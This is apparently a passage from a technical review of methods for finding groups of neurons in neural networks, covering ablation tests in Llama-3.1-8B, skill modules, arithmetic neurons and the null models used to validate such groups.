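The first is ordinary least squares. In the second, $\odot$ and the fraction work entry by entry, $M^+$ keeps the positive entries of a matrix, and $M^-$ keeps the absolute values of the negative entries. An entry of $Y$ grows if the current reconstruction uses too little of that feature on that token, and shrinks if it uses too much. The factor multiplying each entry is never negative, so $Y$ stays nonnegative.

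Finally, the method keeps the largest few percent of entries in each column of $Z$ and sets the rest to zero, which turns each feature into a group of neurons. Keeping 1%, for example, would leave 143 of the 14,336 neurons in a Llama layer in each group. A neuron can appear in many groups or in none.

Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe each feature from the text that activated it most, then generated five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. They measured how closely the model's activations matched the feature on each set. The score is the natural logarithm of the average similarity on fitting sentences divided by the average on neutral ones. If these averages are 0.3 and 0.1, the score is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$.

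More than 75% of features had a positive score, across various layers and models. A positive score is easy to get, because similarities of 0.11 and 0.10 are enough to produce one, and about half of meaningless features would have one by chance. The comparison with other methods is more informative. The features generally scored as well as or better than those of publicly available sparse autoencoders, and better than those of autoencoders with the same number of features and the same training data. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that these smaller autoencoders might have done better with more tuning.

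They also tested whether the features could influence what the model writes. They amplified one feature at a time, at seven strengths and in both directions, and generated eight continuations of "I think that" for each combination. The features steered the text towards the described concept better than sparse autoencoders did, and better than a supervised method that takes the difference between average activations on text with and without the concept. This is good evidence that the groups can produce the concepts, but it does not show that the model relies on them in ordinary text. Ablation would be a better test of that.

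The pattern of overlaps is the most useful result for choosing between separate and shared groups. Features for different weekdays shared a core set of neurons, and each also had its own neurons that promoted or suppressed particular days. When Shafran and colleagues applied the method again to the features themselves, features for JavaScript and Python combined into one for programming. These overlaps seem to link related features, whereas superposition would lead us to expect unrelated features to share neurons too. However, these examples don't show how common overlaps between related features are.

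The method is a limited replacement for separate groups. It used only 100 to 400 features per layer, too few to fully describe what a layer does. It also works within one layer, so it cannot find groups that span layers, like the six "an" neurons. The objective itself would allow neurons from several layers in one table, but the table would be much larger.

### Consequences for separate groups

If superposition is common, a neuron may contribute equally to five unrelated functions. Assigning each neuron to only one group would then leave out four of them. A better clustering algorithm can't fix this, so researchers would need to let groups overlap or group autoencoder features instead of neurons.

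If Cammarata is right, separate groups are a much better fit, but they should contain poles rather than whole neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles would have one main job each in 81% of neurons, and those two jobs could still differ. The chance that every pole in a random group has one main job would be about 53% for six poles, but only about 0.5% for 50. Switching off a large group would therefore nearly always affect something outside its main function, even if the effect was small.

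Even a neuron with one clear function can belong in several groups. The "John" neuron matters for recalling both the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, so a method that links neurons when they matter for the same prediction could connect it to two otherwise unrelated sets of neurons. A neuron that represents days of the week in general is equally easy to interpret but belongs in the groups for all seven days.

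Smaller groups can sometimes solve this. The neurons shared by all days of the week could form one group, and the neurons specific to each day could form seven more, so explaining "Monday" would take two groups instead of one. This works because the overlap is simple. Ten features that overlap in every possible way would divide their neurons into 1,023 groups, most probably too small to be worth naming.

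Some groups in Shilov and colleagues' results for Llama already overlap. Each setting of the resolution parameter puts a neuron in at most one group, but they pooled the groups from six settings, so a neuron can appear in up to six. Pooling allows a small group to sit inside a larger one. It works less well for a neuron like "John", because each setting can still group it with only the password cracker or the Gospel, unless the two are merged.

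## Groups found in language models and how well they explain predictions

An early attempt to apply Filan and colleagues' clustering to a language model used GPT-2 XL. The researcher refined causal tracing, a technique that locates the layers a model relies on to recall a fact, to score single neurons, starting with about 1,200 facts. The researcher then linked neurons that mattered for the same tokens and used the Louvain algorithm to divide each layer's neurons into groups. The researcher considered using spectral clustering and the n-cut to compare the results with those from the image networks, but was unsure how to choose the number of groups.

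The project is weak evidence about GPT-2 XL because it reported no null model and no ablation of the groups, and the researcher was not confident that the code was correct. But it grouped neurons by the contexts they share instead of the weights between them, an approach Shilov and colleagues later used in Llama-3.1-8B on a far larger scale and with causal tests.

### Candidate groups and three tests

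Shilov and colleagues link neurons that appear together unusually often among the five highest-scoring neurons in their layers. The score, activation times gradient, estimates how much the prediction would change if the neuron were removed, so it may be small for neurons that can replace one another, like the six "an" neurons. The method can still find them, because a neuron only has to rank among the top five in its layer, however low its score.

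The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into groups. It moves neurons between groups as long as this improves the constant Potts model score. It then splits groups whose members are poorly connected, treats each resulting group as a single node, and repeats the process. The older Louvain algorithm lacks the splitting step and can return groups made of unconnected pieces.

Shilov and colleagues run Leiden at six settings of the resolution parameter (32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024), pool the results, and discard groups of more than 128 neurons. They also remove 17 "always-on" neurons, which rank in the top five on more than 20% of prompts. They leave out Llama's last two layers because influence there seemed to be spread over more neurons, even on single prompts.

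This produces candidates, which the researchers test on about ten million new prompts. For a given prompt, group and set of layers, they compare the model's normal prediction with its prediction after each of three interventions:

| Test | Neurons switched off in these layers | KL divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Group necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
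| Sufficiency | All except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

The group explains the prompt only if it passes all three tests on the same set of layers. To see how strict the thresholds are, suppose the model initially gives the next token a probability of 1. The KL divergence is then $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the token's probability after the intervention. A divergence of 0.7 means the probability has fallen to 50%, and 0.2 means it is still 82%. The always-on neurons stay on in both the layer test and the sufficiency test, so a group can't pass because of those neurons' effects alone.

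A group can pass the test using only some of its layers. Shilov and colleagues list the group's layers in order and test every unbroken run in that list, so a group with neurons in six layers is tested 21 times on each prompt, and one with neurons in 15 layers is tested 120 times. With thousands of groups, some will pass by chance, so the share of prompts they explain means little without a baseline that is tested as many times.

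### Inside the "an" group

The six "an" neurons are in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the model's top word had an average probability of 57%. Removing the six neurons changed the top word's probability by an average of 42 percentage points, while keeping them and removing the rest changed it by 8. For example, after "Diagnostic services play an", removing the six neurons changed the top prediction from "essential" to "crucial".

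Removing the six neurons changes the model's predictions more (median divergence 4.99) than removing them together with nearly all the others in the same layers (3.15). One possible reason is that some of the other neurons make words like "crucial" more likely, and removing them also removes that influence.

For a few prompts, turning off the group hardly changes the model's prediction. Many of these prompts are common expressions such as "to give you an example", where the model probably has other ways to predict the next word.

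To see how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the group had passed and tried all 64 ways of keeping some members and removing the rest. The other neurons in the six layers stayed off throughout, apart from the always-on ones:

| Group members left on | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
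| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

The neuron in layer 14 explains most of the prediction on its own, yet the group explains the prediction nearly as well without it. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, but the neurons contribute very unequally. The pair in layers 5 and 12 explains the prediction better than the four neurons in layers 2, 8, 12 and 13.

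So much redundancy makes it less clear what the group is. Lange and colleagues suspected that some groups in digit classifiers were sets of near-copies, and Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that some of theirs may just reinforce one or two directions in the residual stream across several layers. Such a group would be real and useful to know about, but it would not be a mechanism with different parts. Other groups are less redundant. In the seven-neuron group that helps to copy a filename, removing one neuron in layer 23 raises the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

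### How many predictions the groups explain

Shilov and colleagues report how many of the new prompts at least one group explains, under stricter and looser requirements:

| Layers a single group must explain | Largest group allowed | Prompts explained |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 128 neurons | 10.3% |
| At least 4 | 128 neurons | 8.7% |
| At least 12 | 128 neurons | 3.3% |
| At least 1 | 16 neurons | 6.7% |
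| At least 8 | 16 neurons | 2.5% |

Coverage was almost the same on the prompts that produced the groups (10.2%), so the groups are not specific to the texts used to find them. A few groups account for a large share of the coverage. At a resolution of 256, ten groups, including the one for "an", explain about 1.5% of prompts.

The random baseline of 3% comes from a smaller run with one million prompts, and its groups are only partly random. Shilov and colleagues took the groups that explained at least one prompt and shuffled neurons between them, one layer at a time. This changed which neurons were grouped together, but each group kept the same number of neurons in the same layers, and each neuron belonged to as many groups as before. The shuffled groups explained 2.91% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for the original groups.

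This is a demanding comparison because both sets of groups consist of the same influential neurons, so the threefold difference is good evidence that the combinations matter. Cao and colleagues' work on image classifiers lacks this kind of test, since it compared the selected neurons only with arbitrary ones.

The shuffled groups probably explain this much because a group needs to pass in only one layer. If one neuron accounts for most of a layer's contribution to a prediction, any group containing that neuron can pass in that layer. Some of the 10.3% may therefore reflect powerful single neurons rather than neurons that belong together.

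The 3.3% for twelve layers is close to the baseline, but the two figures are not comparable because the shuffled groups only had to pass on one layer. A shuffled group would rarely have the right neurons in twelve layers at once, so the 3.3% is probably better evidence of real groups than the 10.3%. Confirming this would require a shuffled baseline with the same twelve-layer requirement.

In the same experiment, the groups that Shilov and colleagues built from activations alone explained slightly fewer prompts than the shuffled groups, which is a poor result for methods that group neurons by their activations. Putting influential neurons in the wrong groups worked about as well as grouping highly active neurons by how often they appeared together. Choosing neurons by the gradient alone explained 6.3% of prompts, so both parts of the score, activation and gradient, help.

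More text of the same kind might not raise coverage much. Coverage was 9.94% in the run with one million prompts and 10.3% in the main run, which used ten times as many. The two figures come from different test prompts, so the comparison is rough. The smaller run's test prompts came only from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. Its similar result suggests that the main run's extra sources, which the researchers chose because they expected small groups of neurons to matter there, did not inflate its figure much.

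The other 90% of predictions may still depend on small groups. The attribution score may miss the right neurons, Leiden may separate them, or the prompts may contain too few examples. A prompt also counts only if switching off the neurons in some tested set of layers substantially changes the prediction, and some prompts may have no such set.

However, "explained" overstates the result, because attention and the untested layers run as usual while a group is tested. Even when twelve layers are tested, most of the model remains intact.

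### What the groups do

Shilov and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sort 5,281 groups into eight classes. These were the groups found at a resolution of 256 that explained at least ten new prompts. For each group, the model saw up to 100 prompts on which it had passed, with Llama's predictions before and after its removal:

| Class | Example | Share of groups | Share of the prompts they explain |
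|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | Predicting "each" at the start of "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Token suppression | Holding back "fraction" | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | Closing a parenthesis | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | Words after "an" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Sub-word completion | Finishing a word that the tokenizer has split | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Topic | Promoting football vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
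| Retrieval and computation | Addition, or copying a name from the text | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Other | No clear pattern | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Only about 150 of the groups deal with grammar, but they account for 15% of the explained prompts. One of them has nine neurons in nine layers and determines whether Llama predicts "is" or "are" after "there". Given "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there", Llama gives "are" a probability of nearly 100%. Without the group, it gives "is" a probability of 65%.

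Some groups respond to more than the last word. The "each other" group promotes "each" only where the phrase "each other" is about to appear. A group of 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 supports multiplication, division and conversions from kilometres to miles. When Llama completes "799 = 17 x", removing this group changes the top answer from the correct 47 to 43.

However, most of what the groups explain is fairly shallow. Groups at this resolution explain 5.7% of all prompts, and 2.9% of those involve retrieval or computation, which is roughly one in 600 of all prompts. Someone studying how Llama recalls a fact or works out an answer will usually not find a group that helps.

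The classes also occur at different depths. Sub-word completion is most common in the first layer, with a second peak around layers 15 to 17. Retrieval and computation peak around layers 17 to 22, and grammar is concentrated from layer 18 onward. Suppression is concentrated in the last of the layers studied, which agrees with earlier findings on suppression neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia.

The labels are less reliable than the ablations. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be wrong or too broad, and present the classes only as an illustration. The model also received only prompts on which a group had passed, so a label can't describe what the group does on other prompts. The instructions specified how rare two of the vaguer labels should be, based on the researchers' review of 1,378 groups. This probably made the model use those labels less often, so the groups may be less clear-cut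 than the table suggests.

The researchers speculate that training sets aside small groups of neurons for tasks that come up often and need an exact answer, such as closing a parenthesis. Dedicated neurons use up capacity, but they may reduce interference from other functions. The pattern in the table fits this idea, but it would also appear if small groups were equally common for rare tasks, because the method finds frequent behaviours more easily.

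### Dividing the whole model by skill

Other researchers have looked for much broader units, such as a part of the model for programming or writing. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides all the MLP neurons in three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models into 5 to 20 modules. MoEfication also assigns every MLP neuron to a group, but these modules can span all layers.

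The method sorts neurons and texts at the same time. It starts with a table $A$ that records how strongly each neuron responds to each text, averaged over the tokens and adjusted so that every neuron has the same mean and spread. Module $k$ consists of a set of neurons $U_k$ and a set of texts $S_k$, and the method maximises the product of two quantities:

$\xi = \frac{\sum_k \sum_{u \in U_k,\, s \in S_k} A_{us}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|}, \quad B = \frac{K}{\sum_k 1/(|U_k||S_k|)}$

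The first is the average activation of neurons on texts in their own module. The second favors modules with similar numbers of neuron–text pairs. The algorithm starts from a rough division, moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the best result, does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

The preference for equal sizes is strong. Two modules with 5,000 pairs each have a $B$ of 5,000, while modules with 9,900 and 100 pairs have a $B$ of only 198. A small module would have to raise the average activation 25-fold to offset this. With ten modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, a typical module has about 50,000 neurons, so a group like the "an" group could not appear.

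Yu and colleagues validate the modules in four ways, none of which changes anything inside the model:

- They show that their method scores higher on $\xi B$ than k-means, spectral clustering and other standard methods. Those methods were not trying to maximise this quantity, so the result shows that the algorithm works, not that the modules are real.
- They plot the average activation of each module's neurons on each module's texts. The values are high where the two match and low elsewhere, which is the pattern the algorithm searched for.
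- They train a simple classifier to tell from the average activation of each module which of seven categories a text belongs to, such as mathematics, translation or writing. With 15 modules in the largest model, it was right 82% of the time. Guessing would give 14%, but modules from k-means gave 79%.
- They ask a language model what the texts that activate each module most have in common.

The classifier is the best of these tests, because the method finds modules without using the categories. But mathematical texts and translations contain different words, and Pochinkov and colleagues found that similar texts share active neurons even in an untrained model. Yu and colleagues compare their modules with those from other clustering methods, but not with random groups or modules from an untrained model. The high accuracy may therefore be due more to differences between the texts than to how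 Qwen2.5 is organised.

The module descriptions raise the same doubt because they name kinds of prompt. One set of five modules corresponded to prompts that assign a persona, short direct queries, text in languages other than English, creative writing, and programming problems. Neurons that respond to short queries do not necessarily help answer them, and only an intervention could show whether they do. With 20 modules instead of 10, programming and writing each split into narrower subjects. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of functions, but sorting the texts more finely would produce much the same pattern.

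Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, did intervene, although their units are not neurons. They work with whole weight matrices, such as one of the matrices in an attention block, in Llama, its chat version, and Vicuna, a model derived from Llama. They build links between these units in three steps:

1. ChatGPT lists the skills that each question requires, for up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets.
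2. A pruning program removes the weights that matter least for each dataset. A unit counts as important for the dataset if many of its weights survive, with less credit if pruning changes the model's accuracy a lot.
3. Combining the two gives the strength of the link between each skill and each unit. Two units then have a strong link to each other if they support the same skills.

The Louvain algorithm divided the units into communities, each with its own mix of skills. The researchers also grouped the skills in the same way, and those groups did not match the usual categories of cognitive science, such as memory or social cognition.

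Bhandari and colleagues then fine-tuned only the community associated with a set of skills and compared this with fine-tuning a random set of units equal in number. The community's weights changed more, but fine-tuning it gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Fine-tuning all units worked best.

This test is fair and has a proper baseline, and the communities failed it. However, it only measures whether training a community is a good way to teach the model something new. A community could still be necessary for a skill the model already has, which ablation would show. The units are also so large that each probably supports many skills. The result is therefore evidence against using these communities in fine-tuning, but it provides little evidence about groups of neurons.

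### Neurons for a single task

Researchers can also start from one task and look for the neurons responsible for it. This approach does not cover the whole model, but it lets them test an explanation in more detail.

Arora and colleagues chose subject–verb agreement, in which the model must continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" rather than "do". They used four sentence templates, ranked neurons by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences for each, and tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 new pairs. Their measure is the difference $m$ between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms. A set of neurons $C$ is faithful if the model still makes the distinction when every other neuron has its average activation:

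$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\emptyset)}$

Here $m(\emptyset)$ is the difference when every neuron has its average activation. For a perfect set, the formula gives 1 for the set and 0 for the neurons outside it. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and the 200 mentioned earlier came close to both values.

Using averages makes the task easier. All sentences from one template have the same structure, so a neuron's average activation can still carry the information that a verb comes next. The 100 neurons only have to supply what differs between sentences, mainly whether the subject is singular or plural. They show where Llama handles grammatical number in these sentences, but they do not fully explain how it predicts a verb.

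The set also isn't divided into groups. For a second task, Arora and colleagues grouped neurons by hand. They asked the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Tracing found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for outputting the name of a capital.

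The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top prediction in a way that fitted the group's name. For instance, suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions. These effects are convincing, but the researchers chose both the neurons and the multipliers, and their explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons.

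Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the grouping, with a method that is close to those for digit classifiers. It describes each neuron on each prompt by two lists: how much each input token contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each of the top five logits. Two neurons are similar if both lists are. If the similarity of the first lists is $a$ and that of the second is $b$, with negative values set to zero, the combined similarity is

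$\frac{2ab}{a + b}$

averaged over the prompts on which both neurons matter. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, this gives 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. The method therefore groups neurons only if they agree both upstream and downstream, the two kinds of similarity that gave Lange and colleagues different groups. Spectral clustering does the rest, with the number of groups chosen by hand.

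On the questions about capitals, ADAG's 64 groups almost never contained neurons with opposite effects on all the logits. Clustering the same lists directly with k-means produced groups in which about 10% of neuron pairs were opposed in this way. But ADAG's groups were not well separated, with a silhouette score of only 0.19. This score runs from −1 to 1 and compares a neuron's similarity to its own group with its similarity to the nearest other group.

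Ablation gave clearer results. Llama normally answers "Austin" to the Dallas question, with a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group that the method had labelled as producing the first token of a capital city changed the answer to "Texas". Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off most of the other groups had little effect on the top answers, which makes it less likely that removing just any set of neurons would have caused the same changes.

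The most complete explanation of a neuron group in a language model so far concerns addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" August is the eighth month, so the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the residual stream from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month.

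They first searched for the few directions in the residual stream that carry the answer, then selected neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors lie largely along those directions. This gave 28 neurons for addition, about 0.2% of the layer. All but one of the neurons they found for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28.

Switching off the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer instead lowered it only to 86%. Most of the remaining errors came from problems with two large numbers, so the researchers think they missed some neurons.

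The 28 neurons divide into groups whose activation repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases. A neuron with period 10, for example, responds the same way to 4, 14 and 24. Each group supplies part of the answer. If the sum is 22, the period-2 neurons indicate that it is even and the period-5 neurons indicate that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so it must end in 2. The neurons with longer periods determine which number ending in 2 it is.

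This grouping is more convincing than most, partly because the neurons in each group write to directions with the same period as their activations, and these directions are perpendicular to those of the other groups. Grouping neurons by response therefore gives the same result as grouping them by effect, unlike in the digit classifiers. The explanation also predicts that the model should have trouble telling odd from even without the two period-2 neurons. When Feucht and colleagues switched those neurons off, probability did move from the correct answer to neighbouring ones with the wrong parity. For the other periods, the evidence that each group has a separate function comes from activations and output directions, not from removing one group at a time.

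These neurons can also be used to check methods that search for neurons without targeting a specific task. Shilov and colleagues ranked the neurons in layer 18 by their average score on addition problems, and 17 of these 28 were in the top 40. Forty random neurons would be unlikely to include even one. The ranking did better on questions about weekdays, finding 14 of 15.

The grouping step recovered less of the structure. The addition group that Shilov and colleagues describe has eight neurons in layers 18 and 19, so it can contain at most eight of the 28 neurons. One possible reason is that neurons with different periods are active on different sums, so they rarely rank in the top five on the same prompt.

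## Comparisons that would test the transfer

Researchers have found neuron groups in digit classifiers and in Llama-3.1-8B, but these results together aren't evidence that the methods transfer, because the studies differed in almost every way. Filan and colleagues grouped neurons by their weights and used shuffled weights as the null model, while Shilov and colleagues grouped neurons by their influence on predictions and tested the groups by ablation. Neither team tried its method on the other kind of network. The measure alone could explain a difference in results, since Lange and colleagues got quite different groups from the same digit classifiers when they changed only the measure.

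### Changing one thing at a time

A more informative test would keep the method fixed and change one property of the network at a time. The design below is a proposal, though researchers have run parts of it with related methods.

| Network | Change from the previous network |
|---|---|
| MLP that classifies digits | – |
| Transformer that classifies digits | Adds attention, a residual stream and several positions |
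| Transformer that sorts short texts into ten topics | Reads text instead of images |
| Small language model | Has a logit for every token instead of ten |
| Larger models from the same family | Have more neurons and layers |

The digit transformer would read each image as a sequence of 16 patches, each 7 by 7 pixels, and produce its ten logits at the last position. The topic classifier is an intermediate step, because going directly from digits to a language model would change both the input and the meaning of the logits at once.

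The first four networks should have about the same number of neurons. TinyStories-1M, a very small language model, has eight layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. With the usual four neurons per stream coordinate in each layer, it has 2,048 neurons. A digit MLP of that size is far larger than the task needs, but using the usual 128 neurons would mix the effect of size with the effects of the other differences between the networks.

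The method has to run on all five kinds of network. This rules out clustering the weight matrices directly, because a transformer has no matrix between the neurons of different MLP blocks. Shilov and colleagues' method needs only activations, gradients and a prediction, so it would also run on a digit classifier. But its settings are hard to keep fixed, because the top five neurons are 2% of a layer with 256 neurons and 0.03% of a layer in Llama. Taking 2% of each Llama layer would select 280 neurons and produce about 3,000 times as many pairs per prompt, while 0.03% of the small layer is less than one neuron. It might be fairer to keep enough neurons to reach a fixed share of each layer's total score, such as half.

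Ablation results are also not directly comparable between the first two networks. In an MLP, all information about the image passes through each hidden layer, so switching off a whole layer leaves the same prediction for every image. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around the layer, which makes it easier for a small group to preserve the prediction. A higher share of explained predictions in the transformer would therefore not mean that its groups are better. Comparisons across networks should instead use the gap between real and random groups within each network.

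Each of the four claims that people make when they say a method transfers needs its own result:

| Claim | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure runs | One rule, chosen in advance, gives usable groups in every network | Each network needs new settings, chosen after seeing the results |
| It finds more structure than a null model | The gap to matched random groups persists in all five | The gap disappears |
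| The groups do identifiable jobs | Descriptions written from some inputs predict the effect of ablation on others | Descriptions of random groups predict it as well |
| The groups explain a useful share | The explained share stays well above that of random groups as models grow | The excess shrinks towards zero |

Where a method fails suggests why. If it works on digits in the MLP but not on digits in the transformer, the obstacle is probably the residual stream or attention, and more text would not help. If the results get worse only as models grow, the method could still be useful for small language models. If it finds nothing in the digit MLP, there is no result to transfer, even if it finds something in Llama.

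Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of factors. Superposition, for example, might need both varied text and a large vocabulary. Adding an MLP that sorts texts into topics would show whether switching from images to text has the same effect in both designs.

Several studies cover part of this path. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) applied one measure of separation to image classifiers, a modular addition transformer, GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, but changed the task, design and size together. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* comes close to the last step. It describes networks of features that are active together in the 270-million- and 1-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, and reports similar values in both for four measures borrowed from brain science. But its units are transcoder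 features rather than neurons, and it ran both models on the same million tokens, so the similarity could come partly from the text. Running the analysis on copies with random weights would show how much.

### A method that did better on small networks

The fullest example of one method on several kinds of network comes from Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*. They grouped directions in the activations instead of neurons, because they expected neurons to be polysemantic. Their method has four steps:

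1. Find the principal components of each layer's activations, drop those that hardly vary, and rescale the rest to equal variance.
2. Working backwards from the output, measure how small changes in each direction affect the next layer. Rotate to the directions with the largest effects and drop those with almost none.
3. Use integrated gradients to calculate how strongly each direction influences each direction in the next layer. The root mean square over the data gives an edge $E_{ij}$.
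4. Divide the resulting graph with the Leiden algorithm, using $\ln(E_{ij}/\epsilon)$ as the edge weight, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest edge the network needs to stay accurate.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the method with plain principal components, which use only part of its first step. They removed the weakest edges from each version until performance dropped, then counted how many edges each needed.

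| Network | Edges needed, compared with principal components | Features and modules |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition transformer | Fewer across attention in all five training runs, but across the MLP in only three | Fewer irrelevant directions, but modules matched the known algorithm only sometimes |
| MLP on CIFAR-10 photographs | Fewer in every layer and all five runs | One direction separates animals from vehicles |
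| TinyStories-1M | Fewer across attention and MLP layers | No clear modules |
| GPT-2 small | Slightly fewer in some layers, with noisy results | No easier to interpret, and no clear modules |

The gains were clearest on CIFAR-10. The network has two hidden layers of 60 neurons, and keeping only 25 of the roughly 3,600 possible edges between them left its accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of its original value. The method also found a single direction in each layer that distinguishes animals from vehicles, whereas principal components spread this distinction over several directions. Setting this direction to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement is unsurprising because the change gives the network part of the answer, but it would not help unless the network used the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles.

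In GPT-2 small, both versions kept the increase in loss below 0.1 with 80% to 95% of their edges removed, though the researchers call that increase relatively large. The first four directions tracked position in the text, and most of the others had no clear meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the method in its current form does not apply to large language models, and suspect that superposition is the reason. A rotation can't give a layer more directions than it has dimensions, so it can't separate features that outnumber those dimensions.

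The results are consistent with that explanation, but also with others. The CIFAR-10 network is an MLP that takes images as input, the addition network is a transformer that takes numbers, and the language models take text, so task and design changed together. The researchers also used different amounts of data for the second step, 10 million tokens with TinyStories-1M but only 512,000 with GPT-2 small, and they acknowledge that this might explain why the smaller model did better.

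The missing modules are even weaker evidence about transfer. The algorithm that transformers learn for modular addition is partly known: they represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies. Ideally, each module would handle one frequency. This mostly happened in one of the five runs, but the researchers say they picked that run because it was the simplest, and they adjusted the resolution parameter for it. The other runs were less clear. The grouping step was already unreliable on the toy task, so its failure on GPT-2 is not an example of a working method breaking down at scale.

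### What each null model rules out

The design also needs the same null models at every step, because each one addresses a different alternative explanation.

| Null model | What it keeps | Explanation it rules out | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled weights | The weights in each layer, in new positions | The sizes of the weights produce the result, however they are arranged | Whether the groups do anything |
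| Random groups matched for size and layer | The trained network | Any neurons from those layers would do | Whether a few powerful neurons are responsible |
| Shuffled groups of influential neurons | The trained network and the same neurons | Influential neurons do as well with any partners | What job the group does |
| Untrained network | The design and the inputs | The design, the inputs or the method produce the result without learning | Which part of training matters |
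| Trained embeddings with random blocks | The vectors that the model looks up for each token | The structure was already in those vectors | What the later layers do with it |

Shuffling weights suits methods that use only the weights. It's less useful for ablation, because a network with shuffled weights no longer makes sensible predictions that removing a group could disrupt. For ablation, the third comparison in the table is the most demanding. Shilov and colleagues used it to get the 3% that they compare with their 10%. Applying it to digit classifiers would show whether the important groups that Hod and colleagues found are more than collections of individually important neurons.

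Methods that build a graph also need a null model for the graph. *A Path Already Walked* (2026) recommends random graphs with the same density for some measures and, for others, random graphs in which every node keeps its number of links. Without the second kind, a few neurons that link to nearly everything could make a graph look organised.

Clusters can beat a null model on one statistic and fail on another. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) clustered attention heads by whether they focus sharply on the same inputs, then switched off one cluster per test. In two dense models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, this did more damage than switching off the same number of random heads, both on ordinary text and on artificial repeated sequences. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, clusters appeared only after Xu divided the prompts by how the model routed them. These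 clusters matched known types of head about three standard deviations better than clusters from a random division of the prompts. But switching off the best one improved the model's predictions, so its heads behaved alike without doing anything useful together, at least on these prompts.

This is a warning for methods that group neurons by activation, although the positive results are less solid than they look. OLMo 1B could hardly do the task on the artificial sequences, predicting the right token only 1% of the time before ablation and 0.25% afterwards. Xu also used only five random sets of heads per test. In one case these five happened to have nearly identical effects, which produced a score of 36 standard deviations.

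### Untrained transformers that look interpretable

An untrained network is the most important null model for descriptions, because people and language models can find a plausible description for almost anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were those where the feature was active.

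In the largest model, features from the trained network and from the random copies scored about equally well. The scores fell to nearly chance only when every token was given a new random embedding each time it appeared. A random network still processes a word in much the same way whenever it occurs, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "cat" in it, and "the word cat" will be an accurate description of that feature.

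The features differed in a way that the scores did not measure. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature active only on "cat" has an entropy of zero, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$. In the trained models, features covered more tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they became more abstract. In the random copies, most remained active on only one or a few tokens. The researchers conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

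Neuron groups need the same comparison with a random network, because many of the groups in Llama concern a particular word or phrase, and such a network could also have neurons that respond to one word. A random network would not have the "an" group's effect on the next word, so the causal tests are much better evidence than the labels.

The random copies of small Pythia models scored clearly worse than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. A null model that is easy to beat on digits could therefore be much harder to beat in the last step. Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than Pythia's actual initial weights did, so they make the stricter comparison.

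### The dead salmon argument

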